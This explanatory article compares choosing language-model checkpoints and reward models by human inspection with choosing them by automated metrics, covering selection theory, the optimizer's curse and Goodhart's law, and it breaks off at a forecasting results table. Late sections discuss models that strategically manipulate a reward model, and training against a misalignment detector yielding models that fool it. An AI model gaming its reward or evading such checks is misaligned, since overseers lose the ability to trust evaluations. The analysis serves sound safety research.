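# Choosing AI checkpoints and reward models by human inspection or by automated metrics

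## How a checkpoint or a reward model gets chosen

Training adjusts a machine-learning model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. Developers periodically save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and checkpoint selection is the decision about which copy to keep. Chatbot developers often also train several candidate reward models, which score a chatbot's responses and so steer its later training, and must choose among them. For either decision, developers can read samples and keep the candidate that seems best, which many of them call a vibe check, or they can compute scores and keep the candidate with the best score. Some teams do both. It is unsettled which method finds the better model. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned developers to one method or the other, so nearly all the evidence is indirect.

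### Where the candidates come from

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. After pretraining, it often does little more than continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output named George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar.

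Three further steps turn such a model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on example questions with good answers, using the same next-token objective. They then collect human comparisons between pairs of responses and fit a reward model to them. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a rule that turns prompts into responses, and they call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Many recipes add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. Newer recipes also include tasks with checkable answers, where a program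 supplies the reward by running tests or consulting an answer key.

Each of these training stages produces checkpoints. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) ran fine-tuning for 249, 252 or 756 steps and saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and at the end, which gave 10, 11 or 31 candidates per run. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, saved checkpoints more often, after every update in its reinforcement-learning stage.

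The number of candidates grows with the number of training runs. For a new pretrained model, Lambert recommends trying about ten learning rates (the size of each update), narrowing the range and trying again, then repeating the best few settings with different random seeds. If each run saves ten checkpoints, the first sweep alone produces about a hundred candidates.

The choice of checkpoint can matter. Across 75 runs, Chang and colleagues measured a median gap of 3.5 percentage points in accuracy between the best and worst checkpoints of the same run. Some of that gap must be noise, since a finite set of test questions will favor some checkpoints by chance, but many published improvements to training methods are smaller than 3.5 points.

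### How a reward model turns comparisons into scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that puts out a single number in place of text. Its training data consist of prompts with two responses each, one that a person (or, often now, another model) chose and one that the same judge rejected. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If response A has score $r_A$ and response B has score $r_B$, then

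$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people would choose A in 73 comparisons out of 100. A gap of 3 between the scores would raise that to 95. Training minimises a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. In the second case, the next update moves the two scores towards the opposite order.

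Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference between them. One reward model's scores can still rank any number of checkpoints, but the raw scores of two reward models have no common zero, so an average of 4 under one and 2 under the other is no evidence of which reward model is better.

### Ways of choosing a checkpoint

The easiest option is to keep the last checkpoint and delete the rest. Chang and colleagues treat this as the baseline that any more complex rule has to outperform.

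Validation loss is the oldest of the cleverer rules. Before training, the developer sets aside some prompts with reference answers. Afterwards the developer feeds each prompt and answer through each checkpoint and records, at every position, the probability that the checkpoint gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss, also called negative log-likelihood or NLL, is an average over all N answer tokens:

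$$\text{NLL}(c) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p_c(y_j \mid \text{prompt}, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Validation loss is the average negative log of the probability a checkpoint gives each token in a set of reference answers. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and a token with probability 0.1 adds 2.30. The checkpoint with the lowest average is chosen. This takes little compute because the checkpoints don't have to generate any text, but it measures how well a checkpoint predicts someone else's answers rather than the quality of its own, which are what users will see. Loss and task performance can favor very different checkpoints. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a study of models fine-tuned to act as agents, validation loss was lowest after the first pass through the data in 10 of 11 runs, but the checkpoint that solved the most tasks always came from the third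 pass or later. The disagreement seems much smaller in pretraining. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), a study of models trained on Arabic and English, reports that the lowest-loss checkpoint typically scored less than half a point below the run's peak accuracy on Arabic questions.

Benchmark scores come closer to actual use. The checkpoint answers a fixed set of questions, a program extracts each final answer and compares it with a key, and the score is the percentage correct. Developers seldom rely on a single benchmark. *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers of a Japanese language model extended the length of text it could handle. They saved a checkpoint every 0.25 billion tokens and scored each one on two tests, one of finding an entry in a long list and one of general Japanese writing. They chose the checkpoint with the best balance between the two because the top scorer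 on the list test might have lost some general ability. Choosing by balance adds some human judgement to an automated method, unless a formula fixes the weight of each test beforehand.

Benchmark scores are also noisy. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the standard deviation of each benchmark score across three runs of the same model. It was 0.16 points for PopQA, a trivia test, and 1.48 for GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A one-point lead on GPQA is therefore very weak evidence that a checkpoint is better than its neighbour.

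If training already uses a reward, the developer can reuse it to choose a checkpoint. The developer usually samples responses to fresh prompts from every checkpoint, scores them with the reward model and keeps the checkpoint with the highest average. *PragReST* did this with an automated judge of correctness instead of a reward model, scoring answers to questions not used in training the same way as during training. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) doesn't use fresh prompts. For each checkpoint, it takes the samples from the training steps just before the save, keeps the small share on which the model was least certain (3%, for instance), and averages their rewards. Both approaches select on the same quantity that training has been increasing for hundreds of steps, so they are especially prone to Goodhart's law, the tendency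 of a measure to stop tracking its target once people use it to choose or optimise.

For open-ended requests with no answer key, developers often use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare other models' responses. The judge receives a user's question with one response from the checkpoint and one from a fixed opponent. Lambert reproduces widely used instructions from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, ignore the order and length of the responses, explain briefly, then output A, B or a tie. The checkpoint's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its response. *Olmo 3* notes that LLM judges tend to favour longer responses. Telling them to ignore length doesn't prevent this, and some benchmarks of this type now correct for length arithmetically.

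Choosing by user votes combines automated metrics with human reading. People supply the judgements, but a formula adds them up, and nobody has to form an overall view of any candidate. *PAN 2* (2026), which presents a model for simulating environments, describes a choice among three candidates, each made by merging, or taking a weighted average of the parameters of several checkpoints. Reviewers stated a preference for each pair of outputs, and the team converted the votes into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, which is equivalent to the Bradley-Terry model in different units. The released candidate finished 17.7 points ahead of one rival, with a 95% interval from −34.1 to 90.8. On the usual Elo scale, that lead corresponds to winning about 52.5% of comparisons, with an interval from 45% to 63%. The developers concluded that the votes did not resolve which candidate people preferred.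 Detecting small differences takes many human votes, which are expensive.

An A/B test collects the same kind of evidence from a live product. Different users get different versions, and the developer compares their ratings or how much they use each one. OpenAI has made small A/B tests a stage of its release process. The prompts come from real use, which no benchmark can fully match, but a live trial suits two or three finalists better than thirty-one checkpoints.

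Inspection without a tally is the method furthest from automated metrics. A developer writes a few dozen prompts, runs two or more checkpoints on each, and reads the responses side by side, ideally with the checkpoint names hidden. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) studied what people look for when they do this. It collected public write-ups in which someone tried named models on a concrete prompt and judged them qualitatively, then grouped the recurring criteria, such as clarity. The write-ups came from people who chose to publish their impressions, so the collection is a guide to what readers look for but not evidence of how well they choose.

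In practice, teams use the methods in sequence. For the reinforcement-learning stage of its chat model, the *Olmo 3* team ranked checkpoints by average benchmark score and broke ties using benchmarks on which longer answers do not help. It also looked at response length, and finally read answers to catch faults the benchmarks missed, which could in effect rule out a high-scoring checkpoint. The team had also put off choosing between two earlier candidates, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but read better, by starting this stage from both.

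Merging checkpoints can reduce the need to pick a single one, but someone still has to decide which merge to release. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compares 22 merged checkpoints with the single checkpoint the model's developers had already selected, using the same benchmarks. The best merges involved trade-offs, and the developers did not consider merging a decisive source of extra capability.

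### Choosing a reward model

Developers can judge a chatbot checkpoint directly by its outputs, because those are what users will see. A reward model produces scores, so developers can either check whether the scores rank responses correctly or train a policy on them and evaluate the policy.

Checking whether a reward model ranks responses in the right order is quick. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model scores one correct response and three wrong ones and gets credit if it scores the correct one highest, so guessing would earn 25%. Best-of-n sampling takes slightly more work. The developer draws n responses to each prompt from a fixed model, keeps the one the reward model scores highest, and measures how good the kept responses are. This requires no training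 and shows how well the reward model chooses among many plausible responses.

Training a policy is the most important test of a reward model for RLHF, but it is slow. Lambert quotes the Olmo team's account that the final reinforcement-learning runs for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about five days, and that continuing the best of them took another 21 days on 224 GPUs. That continuation used roughly 113,000 GPU-hours. The rewards in those runs came from answer checkers and an LLM judge, but comparing five reward models properly would take five runs, each with its own checkpoints to choose from. A benchmark can't fully replace this training. Malik and colleagues found that a policy can turn out much worse when its reward model comes from a different family of base models than the policy does, so the top scorer on their benchmark may be the wrong choice for a particular policy.

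A developer inspects a reward model by reading the responses it scored, because the scores alone don't show whether it judged them well. One method is to sample many responses to the same prompt, sort them by score and read the top few. If they are all long, or full of headings, or flattering to the user, reinforcement learning will probably produce more of the same. Another method is to take human comparisons that the reward model has not trained on and read the pairs where it scored the rejected response higher, starting with the widest margins. Some of those will be annotators' mistakes. The rest show where the reward model goes wrong, which an accuracy figure of, say, 80% doesn't reveal.

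### What counts as a better choice

To compare ways of choosing, it helps to have a measure of how much a choice costs. Decision theorists use regret, the gap in true quality between the best candidate available and the one chosen. If $q(c)$ is the true quality of candidate $c$ and $\hat{c}$ is the candidate chosen, then

$$\text{regret} = \max_{c}\, q(c) - q(\hat{c})$$

If three checkpoints have true accuracies of 70, 73 and 73.5, picking the second falls half a point short of the best, and picking the first falls 3.5 points short. Counting how often a method finds the best checkpoint would treat these two errors alike, so lower average regret, the average shortfall from the best candidate, is the better standard. Two methods that choose from the same candidates can be compared by regret without knowing the best candidate's quality, because that maximum cancels and the difference in their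 regret equals the difference in quality between their picks.

Studies cannot measure true quality directly, so they use a substitute, such as accuracy on new questions or the votes of new judges. The choice of substitute can bias the result. Accuracy on new maths problems favours a rule that selects on accuracy on old maths problems, and it misses faults in tone that a reader would notice. Human votes favour selection by human inspection, and they reflect any bias towards long or confident answers that the voters share with the person who made the choice.

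## What selection theory predicts for each way of choosing

A standard formula relates the regret from choosing a checkpoint to how closely the developer's signal tracks true quality. Animal breeders and personnel psychologists use versions of it to predict the gain from keeping the top scorers on an imperfect test. The formula applies to both a benchmark average and a reader's impression, so developers can use it to compare the two on one scale.

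### The gain from picking the top scorer

Write candidate i's score as a sum of three parts:

$$s_i = q_i + b_i + e_i$$

True quality is $q_i$. The bias $b_i$ consistently raises or lowers a candidate's score without making the candidate better or worse. For example, if a judge likes long answers, checkpoints that write longer ones have a positive bias. The noise $e_i$ would be different on new prompts. We assume that the three parts are independent and that each is roughly normally distributed across candidates.

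Validity is the correlation between quality and the noise-free part of the signal. Reliability is the share of the signal's variance that isn't noise. With $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of each part,

$$V = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_b^2}}, \qquad R = \frac{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

Multiplying $V$ by the square root of $R$ leaves $\sigma_q$ divided by the standard deviation of the whole signal, which is the correlation $\rho$ between signal and quality. For normal variables, a candidate whose signal lies z standard deviations above average has an expected quality $\rho z \sigma_q$ above average. The top scorer among k candidates lies $m_k$ standard deviations up on average, where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. So

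$$\text{expected gain} = V\sqrt{R}\;\sigma_q\, m_k$$

This is the gain over a checkpoint picked at random. The last checkpoint is usually better than a random one, so a developer should expect a smaller gain over keeping the last checkpoint.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper on decision analysis, lists $m_k$ as 0.56 for two candidates, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. It then grows very slowly. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues) puts it at about 2.5 for a hundred candidates and 3.2 for a thousand.

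In this example with made-up numbers, the true quality of ten checkpoints has a standard deviation of 2 points. An automated metric has validity 0.6 and reliability 0.9, so it precisely measures something slightly different from true quality. Inspection has validity 0.9 and reliability 0.3, because the reader looks for the right things in too few samples.

| Signal | Correlation with quality | Expected gain (points) |
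|---|---|---|
| Metric alone | 0.57 | 1.75 |
| Inspection alone | 0.49 | 1.52 |
| Average of both, independent errors | 0.66 | 2.04 |
| Average of both, identical bias | 0.62 | 1.91 |
| Average of both, signals correlated at 0.7 | 0.58 | 1.77 |
| Perfect signal | 1.00 | 3.08 |

The metric wins by less than a quarter of a point, and the average of the two beats either. If two signals on the same scale have correlations $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ with quality and $c$ with each other, their average has correlation

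$$\rho_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\rho_1+\rho_2}{\sqrt{2+2c}}$$

If the errors are independent, the two signals correlate only because both track quality, so their correlation c is 0.57 × 0.49, or 0.28. A 50-50 average then has a correlation of 0.664 with quality, and ideal weights would raise that only to 0.667. Researchers have also tested 50-50 averages for choosing forecasting models.

Averaging helps less when the two signals share errors. If the reader and the metric were equally biased toward long answers, c would rise to 0.46 and the gain would fall to 1.91. At c = 0.7 the gain would be 1.77, hardly better than the metric alone. A shared bias alone can't produce a correlation that high when inspection is this noisy. The two signals would also have to share nearly all of their random noise, which could happen only if the reader judged the same responses that the metric had scored. A team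 that wants a second opinion from its readers should therefore give them responses the metric hasn't scored.

The metric's lead over inspection would disappear if inspection's reliability rose from 0.3 to 0.4. Inspection would gain 2.77 points with unlimited reading, while the metric would gain only 1.85 with unlimited test questions, because more data removes noise but not bias.

The metric costs less per checkpoint than a human reader, so a developer can run it on every checkpoint. If it scored a hundred candidates while the reader managed ten, its gain would rise to about 2.85, provided the hundred were as varied as the original ten. Checkpoints saved 25 steps apart in one run are often nearly the same model, so 31 of them may be equivalent to only a few independent draws.

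### How much reading is enough

If a checkpoint would beat its opponent in a share p of all possible comparisons, the share it wins in n independent comparisons has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When the true win rate is near 50%, the standard error of the measured win rate is about 11 percentage points with 20 comparisons and 1.6 with 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. With only 20, a checkpoint that would win 60% of the time in the long run has about a one-in-four chance of winning 10 or fewer.

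The effect on reliability depends on how far apart the candidates are. If the checkpoints' long-run win rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, then 20 comparisons per checkpoint give a reliability of 0.17, 43 give the 0.3 in the example, and 1,000 give 0.91. To do as well as the example's metric, the reader would need 67 comparisons per checkpoint, or 670 for all ten. At three minutes each, that is about 34 hours of reading, which is feasible but far more than most people mean by a vibe check.

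This arithmetic counts each reading only as a win or a loss, but readers learn more than that. If a checkpoint breaks off mid-sentence in 10% of its responses, someone who reads 20 samples has an 88% chance of seeing this at least once. For a fault in 1% of responses, the chance is 18%. A short reading session is therefore a fairly good way to reject a broken checkpoint, even though it can't reliably rank ten similar ones.

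### Why the winner's score is too high

Even if every score is unbiased, the highest one on average overstates its candidate's quality. Smith and Winkler call this the optimizer's curse. Many people call it the winner's curse, a name from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let A be the candidate with the highest estimate, B the one that is truly best, and a candidate's error its estimate minus its true value. A's error is at least as large as A's estimate minus B's true value, because B is at least as good as A. That difference is at least as large as B's error, because A has the highest estimate. B's identity doesn't depend on the measurements, so B's error averages zero, and A's error must therefore average at least zero.

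The overstatement can be as large as the differences developers care about. If ten candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by noise, the top score will be too high by 1.54 standard deviations of that noise on average. With the Olmo 3 team's figure of 1.48 points for the standard deviation on GPQA, the top candidate would appear 2.3 points better than it is.

Real differences between the candidates shrink the effect, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three candidates spaced one standard deviation of noise apart, the top scorer is the true best 73% of the time, and its score is 0.54 standard deviations too high on average. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the original figure of 0.22, which came from a simulation error.

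Errors common to all the candidates do less harm. If a set of test questions happens to be easy, every checkpoint scores higher and the ranking stays the same. Smith and Winkler therefore expect positively correlated errors to reduce the disappointment. This is a good reason to give every checkpoint the same prompts, whether a program or a person judges the responses.

A retest on fresh prompts corrects only the part of the overstatement that comes from luck. In the worked example, the checkpoint that wins on the metric appears 5.4 points better than average. Its lead would still be 4.9 points on a retest, although its true lead is 1.75. The checkpoint that wins on inspection appears 6.2 points better than average, but its lead would fall to 1.9 on a retest, and its true lead is 1.5. Luck causes most of the overstatement from inspection here, but the metric's bias recurs on every retest.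 Chang and colleagues measure the part due to luck by choosing a checkpoint on half of the questions and scoring it on both halves. They call the difference between the two scores "same-item optimism".

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards a prior expectation. In the normal model, this means multiplying each candidate's lead over the average by $\rho^2$, which reduces the metric's 5.4 points to 1.75. If every candidate's score is equally noisy, the correction doesn't change the ranking, so the developer picks the same checkpoint but expects a smaller gain. The ranking can change when some scores are noisier than others, for example because the developer has read 200 samples from one candidate and 20 from another.

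Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. One answer is to estimate them from the candidates' own scores with a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Two papers took this approach, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. This only partly solves the problem for checkpoints, because repeated scores can show how much of the variation is noise but can't separate merit from a persistent bias without some outside measure of quality.

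### When a wider search picks a worse model

A noisy score can also lead a developer to a worse model. Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed this with small classifiers in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 points each and tuned a classifier's settings on each to minimise its estimated error. The estimated error fell throughout the tuning, but the average true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose slowly, as the tuning began to fit chance patterns in the sample.

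They then compared two versions of the classifier on 13 standard datasets. The simple version used one scale setting for all the input features, and the flexible version used a separate setting for each. The flexible version can copy the simple one by making its settings equal, so its best possible performance can't be lower. Yet it did significantly better on only one dataset and significantly worse on most. On a heart disease dataset, the flexible version had the better selection score, but its error rate was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version.

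The gain formula doesn't predict this, because it assumes that all candidates come from the same distribution, so adding more never reduces the expected gain. Cawley and Talbot's flexible classifier had many extra settings that fit the sample well but performed worse in reality. Choosing among ten checkpoints from one run matches the formula fairly closely. A team that tunes its learning rate, data mixture and merging weights against the same 300 validation questions is closer to Cawley and Talbot's experiment, and each setting it adds increases the risk of overfitting to those questions.

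Their results also give metrics some support. Cawley and Talbot argue that low noise matters at least as much as lack of bias in a score used for selection. An unbiased score is right on average over many samples, but a developer has only one sample, and on that sample a noisy score may be highest for a candidate far from the best. A biased score that reliably peaks near the best candidate will do better. By this argument, an imperfect benchmark is better than twenty readings if its bias is modest and stays the same across the candidates' whole range.

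### Four ways for a signal to stop tracking quality

The gain formula uses a fixed correlation between signal and quality, but under Goodhart's law that correlation can weaken or vanish. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can affect inspection as well as metrics. Except for the case of answer length, the examples below are hypothetical.

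Regressional Goodhart is another name for the winner's curse. Selecting for a high score also selects for the difference between the score and the goal. A checkpoint may top a benchmark partly because it guessed well on a dozen multiple-choice questions, or a reader may prefer it because one of its twenty samples was a wonderful poem. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest kind of Goodhart to overcome, since Bayesian shrinkage corrects for it, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate.

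In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between a measure and its target no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low at speeds above its design range. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong. Between scores of 40% and 90%, a higher score is good evidence of a better checkpoint. Above 97%, a checkpoint can improve its score only by reproducing the key's mistakes, probably because the test leaked into its training data. Human readers have similar limits. Someone who can easily tell a bad proof from a decent one may have only the polish of the writing to go on when both proofs are beyond their own mathematics.

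The harm from selecting on an imperfect measure depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure equal to the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, harder selection brings diminishing returns but does not become counterproductive. If the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, so that very large errors are much more common than very large values of the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. The normal model is therefore least trustworthy for a candidate whose score is far above all the rest, and such a candidate deserves a careful reading before anyone relies on its score.

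Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to score length, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses this case to show how optimising the score could produce longer answers that are no better. A developer who notices that the top-scoring checkpoints write at length, and adds long answers to the training data, may raise scores without improving the answers. The same can happen with human inspection. Suppose readers favour checkpoints that admit uncertainty, because those checkpoints have tended to know their own limits. If a developer then instructs the model to hedge, it will seem more trustworthy to readers without knowing its limits any better. Choosing among finished checkpoints doesn't change them, so Manheim and Garrabrant would class a mistake at that stage as regressional or extremal.

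Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. A data supplier that knows which benchmark its customer uses can fill the training data with near copies of the test questions. A team that knows which ten prompts the head of research always tries can polish the answers to those ten. Inspection has some advantage if the inspector makes up new prompts on the day, since nobody can prepare for them as they can for a public benchmark.

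The other party could also be the model itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models it tested too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically, and cautioned that its results might not hold for models that could. That judgement is four years old, so it offers little reassurance about current models.

### Choosing puts less pressure on a signal than training does

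A choice among k candidates carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits of information, which is 3.3 bits for ten checkpoints and about 5 for 31. Training can use far more. A reinforcement-learning run of 500 updates, each with 512 scored responses, collects 256,000 scores, which could carry up to 256,000 bits even if each score were only a pass or a fail.

The number of bits is an upper limit on the selection pressure, not a direct measure of harm. The mechanism also matters, because a developer who picks from ten checkpoints can be misled by a flaw in the metric only if one of the ten already exploits it, whereas training can create the exploit by moving the weights towards anything that raises the score. Small choices still add up, and a team that accepts or rejects a hundred successive updates by the same metric has applied up to a hundred bits of selection.

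This difference affects reward models in particular. Picking one of five takes barely more than two bits, but the developer then trains a policy against the chosen model for hundreds of steps. A flaw that hardly affected the choice can come to dominate the policy's behavior, so a reward model's accuracy on ordinary responses may be a poor predictor of how reliable it will be during training.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues from the contrast between choosing and training. In its example, developers have a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned AI, meaning one with the goals they intend. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail, but a slight change to a misaligned model's weights would be enough to make it pass.

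If the developers train without the test and discard every model that fails it, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. This follows from Bayes' rule, since aligned models start at odds of 10 to 90 and passing the test multiplies those odds by 9. About 18% of models would pass, so the developers would need five or six training runs on average for each model they kept. If they instead add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, the post guesses that the chance would stay near 10%, because training would mostly turn detectably misaligned models into undetectably misaligned ones. Unlike the 50% figure, which follows from the assumptions, this guess is an intuition about gradient descent, as the post acknowledges.

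The post gives the example of two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed does speak French. Bob advertises the prize and the sentence on a poster one street away, so passers-by look up the translation and he learns nothing about whether they speak French.

The post concedes that real validation isn't random resampling, because developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next. They can also overfit a validation set, though the post considers this much less of a problem in practice. It also concedes that if only 1% of models were aligned and passing the test only doubled the odds, a model that passed would have a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter added that the training ideas probably succeed or fail together, because most will work if alignment is easy and almost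 none will if it is hard, so a test helps mainly when some work and others don't.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a longer reply, disputes the general rule that developers should keep such a test out of training. The odds that a passing model is aligned are the odds before the test multiplied by how much more often aligned models pass:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}$$

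Training on the test can change both factors on the right. Suppose it made the test worthless but raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, perhaps because it shaped the model's values early, while the model was too weak to fake them. The developers would then have a 60% chance of an aligned model, better than the 50% from discarding failures, and would need only one run. The reply also argues that each failed run is evidence against the whole list of ideas, so developers should use a good test on throwaway runs to find out which ideas to abandon.

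The reply is right that the formula alone doesn't settle the matter. Both sides also accept that developers usually learn less about a model from a test once they have trained the model to pass it, and this matters more for choosing checkpoints. When developers choose a reinforcement-learning checkpoint by the reward it was trained on, the candidates resemble the people who have read Bob's poster rather than random draws from a population unfamiliar with the test.

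Training on a score raises the score's bias along with quality, and late checkpoints may differ mostly in bias. If the correlation between score and quality among them drops to zero, the gain formula implies that choosing the top scorer is no better than choosing at random. The correlation can even turn negative late in training, when over-optimisation causes the reward to keep rising while true quality falls. At a correlation of −0.2, the top scorer in the ten-checkpoint example will be about 0.6 points worse on average than a random pick.

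Switching from the training reward to another signal helps only to the extent that their errors differ. An LLM judge that favors long answers, as the reward model does, makes much the same error. Human readers also share some of the reward model's errors, because it learned from human comparisons and RLHF has already made the policy more appealing to people. Readers get a more independent signal by checking the facts or running the code than by judging which answer seems better. Developers can also reserve a set of prompts or a group of readers for the final choice and keep it out of training and earlier decisions.

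## Experiments that set human choice of forecasting models against a statistical rule

Business forecasters face a problem similar to choosing among checkpoints. Their software offers several models for predicting next year's sales, and they have to pick one before they know the actual figures. Some let a formula pick, and others look at charts of the forecasts and pick for themselves. Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues (2018) compared the two approaches in *Judgmental selection of forecasting models*, which they believe was the first experiment on the question. People and the formula chose among the same models, and the researchers could check every choice against the actual outcomes, which is rarely possible with chatbots.

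### Four models and a formula

All four models in the experiment use exponential smoothing, one of the commonest methods in business forecasting. The simplest keeps a running estimate of the current level of sales and moves it part of the way towards each new monthly figure:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}$$

Here $y_t$ is the latest figure, $\ell_t$ is the level and $\alpha$ sets how fast the level moves. If the level is 100, the new figure is 120 and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the level rises to 106, and the model forecasts 106 for every future month. A second model adds a seasonal adjustment for each calendar month, so December can always come out higher than January. A third adds a damped trend, a slope that flattens over time. With a slope of 5 and a damping factor of 0.9, the forecast rises by 4.5 in the first month, 4.05 in the second, and so on. The fourth has both the seasonal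 adjustment and the damped trend.

The formula was Akaike's information criterion, or AIC, a standard rule for choosing among statistical models. Hyndman (2023), in *AIC calculations*, gives it as

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\log L$$

where $k$ is the number of parameters the model estimates and $L$ is its likelihood, which measures how probable the model makes the past data. The model with the lowest AIC wins. The second term resembles validation loss, but AIC computes it on the same data that set the model's parameters, so it needs the first term as a penalty. Otherwise the most flexible model would nearly always win.

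Hyndman shows that for a linear regression on $n$ observations, the AIC reduces to $2k + n\log(\text{MSE})$ plus a constant, where $k$ is the number of parameters and MSE is the average squared error. With 60 observations, one extra parameter therefore lowers the AIC only if it cuts the squared error by more than 3.3%, and twelve extra parameters would have to cut it by about a third.

### What the participants did

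The researchers took 32 monthly series from the M3-Competition, a collection of 3,003 real series that forecasters often use to test methods. They cut each series to six years, fitted the four models to the first five and hid the sixth. Participants then had to choose the model they thought would best predict the hidden year.

Participants were randomly assigned to one of two conditions. In the first, 341 people picked a model from a list after clicking through the options to see each forecast. In the second, 352 people ticked boxes to indicate whether the data showed a trend or seasonality, or both, and their answers determined the model. For example, ticking seasonality but not trend selected the seasonal model without a trend. This group also had extra plots to help them spot the two patterns, and the forecast on the chart updated whenever they changed a box.

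More than 900 people signed up and 693 finished, including 487 students, 90 forecasting practitioners and 44 researchers. The task took about half an hour, or just under a minute per series, and the top 20 performers were to receive £50 each. The experiment had no attention checks.

The 32 series came in four rounds of eight. One round showed only the forecasts, another added each model's fit to past data, a third added its AIC instead, and the fourth showed all three. The extra information made little difference to how well people chose. This is slightly odd, since anyone who saw the AIC values could have matched the formula by choosing the model with the lowest. Because two of the rounds showed the AIC, people's choices in those rounds were not fully independent of the formula, although its influence was probably small if the numbers had so little effect.

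### Two measures of forecast error

The verdict on people and AIC depends on how one measures error. The mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, divides each month's error by that month's actual figure and averages the results:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\frac{|y_i-f_i|}{y_i}$$

where $f_i$ is the forecast, $y_i$ is the actual figure and $H$ is the number of months, which was 12 in this experiment. The mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, divides the average error by the average month-to-month change in the data used for fitting:

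$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{average of } |y_i-f_i| \text{ over the forecast months}}{\text{average of } |y_t-y_{t-1}| \text{ over the fitted months}}$$

If sales typically changed by 10 units from one month to the next and the forecasts miss by 9.7 units on average, MASE is 9.7/10, or 0.97. Values above 1 are not alarming. *Error measures*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, notes that the top of the fraction covers forecasts many months ahead, while the bottom covers changes over a single month.

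MAPE is easier to understand, but it favours low forecasts. The chapter illustrates this with the roll of a die. The average roll is 3.5, and always forecasting 3.5 gives an expected MAPE of 71%. Always forecasting 2 gives an expected MAPE of 52%, though 2 is much too low. When the die shows 1, a forecast of 3.5 is 250% too high, while the error for a forecast of 2 is never more than 100%. MASE does not favour low forecasts, because it gives an error of 2 units the same weight whether the actual figure is high or low.

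### One person against the formula

The results below are averages across the 32 series, and lower is better on both measures.

| How the forecast was chosen | MASE | MAPE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 1.104 | 24.52 |
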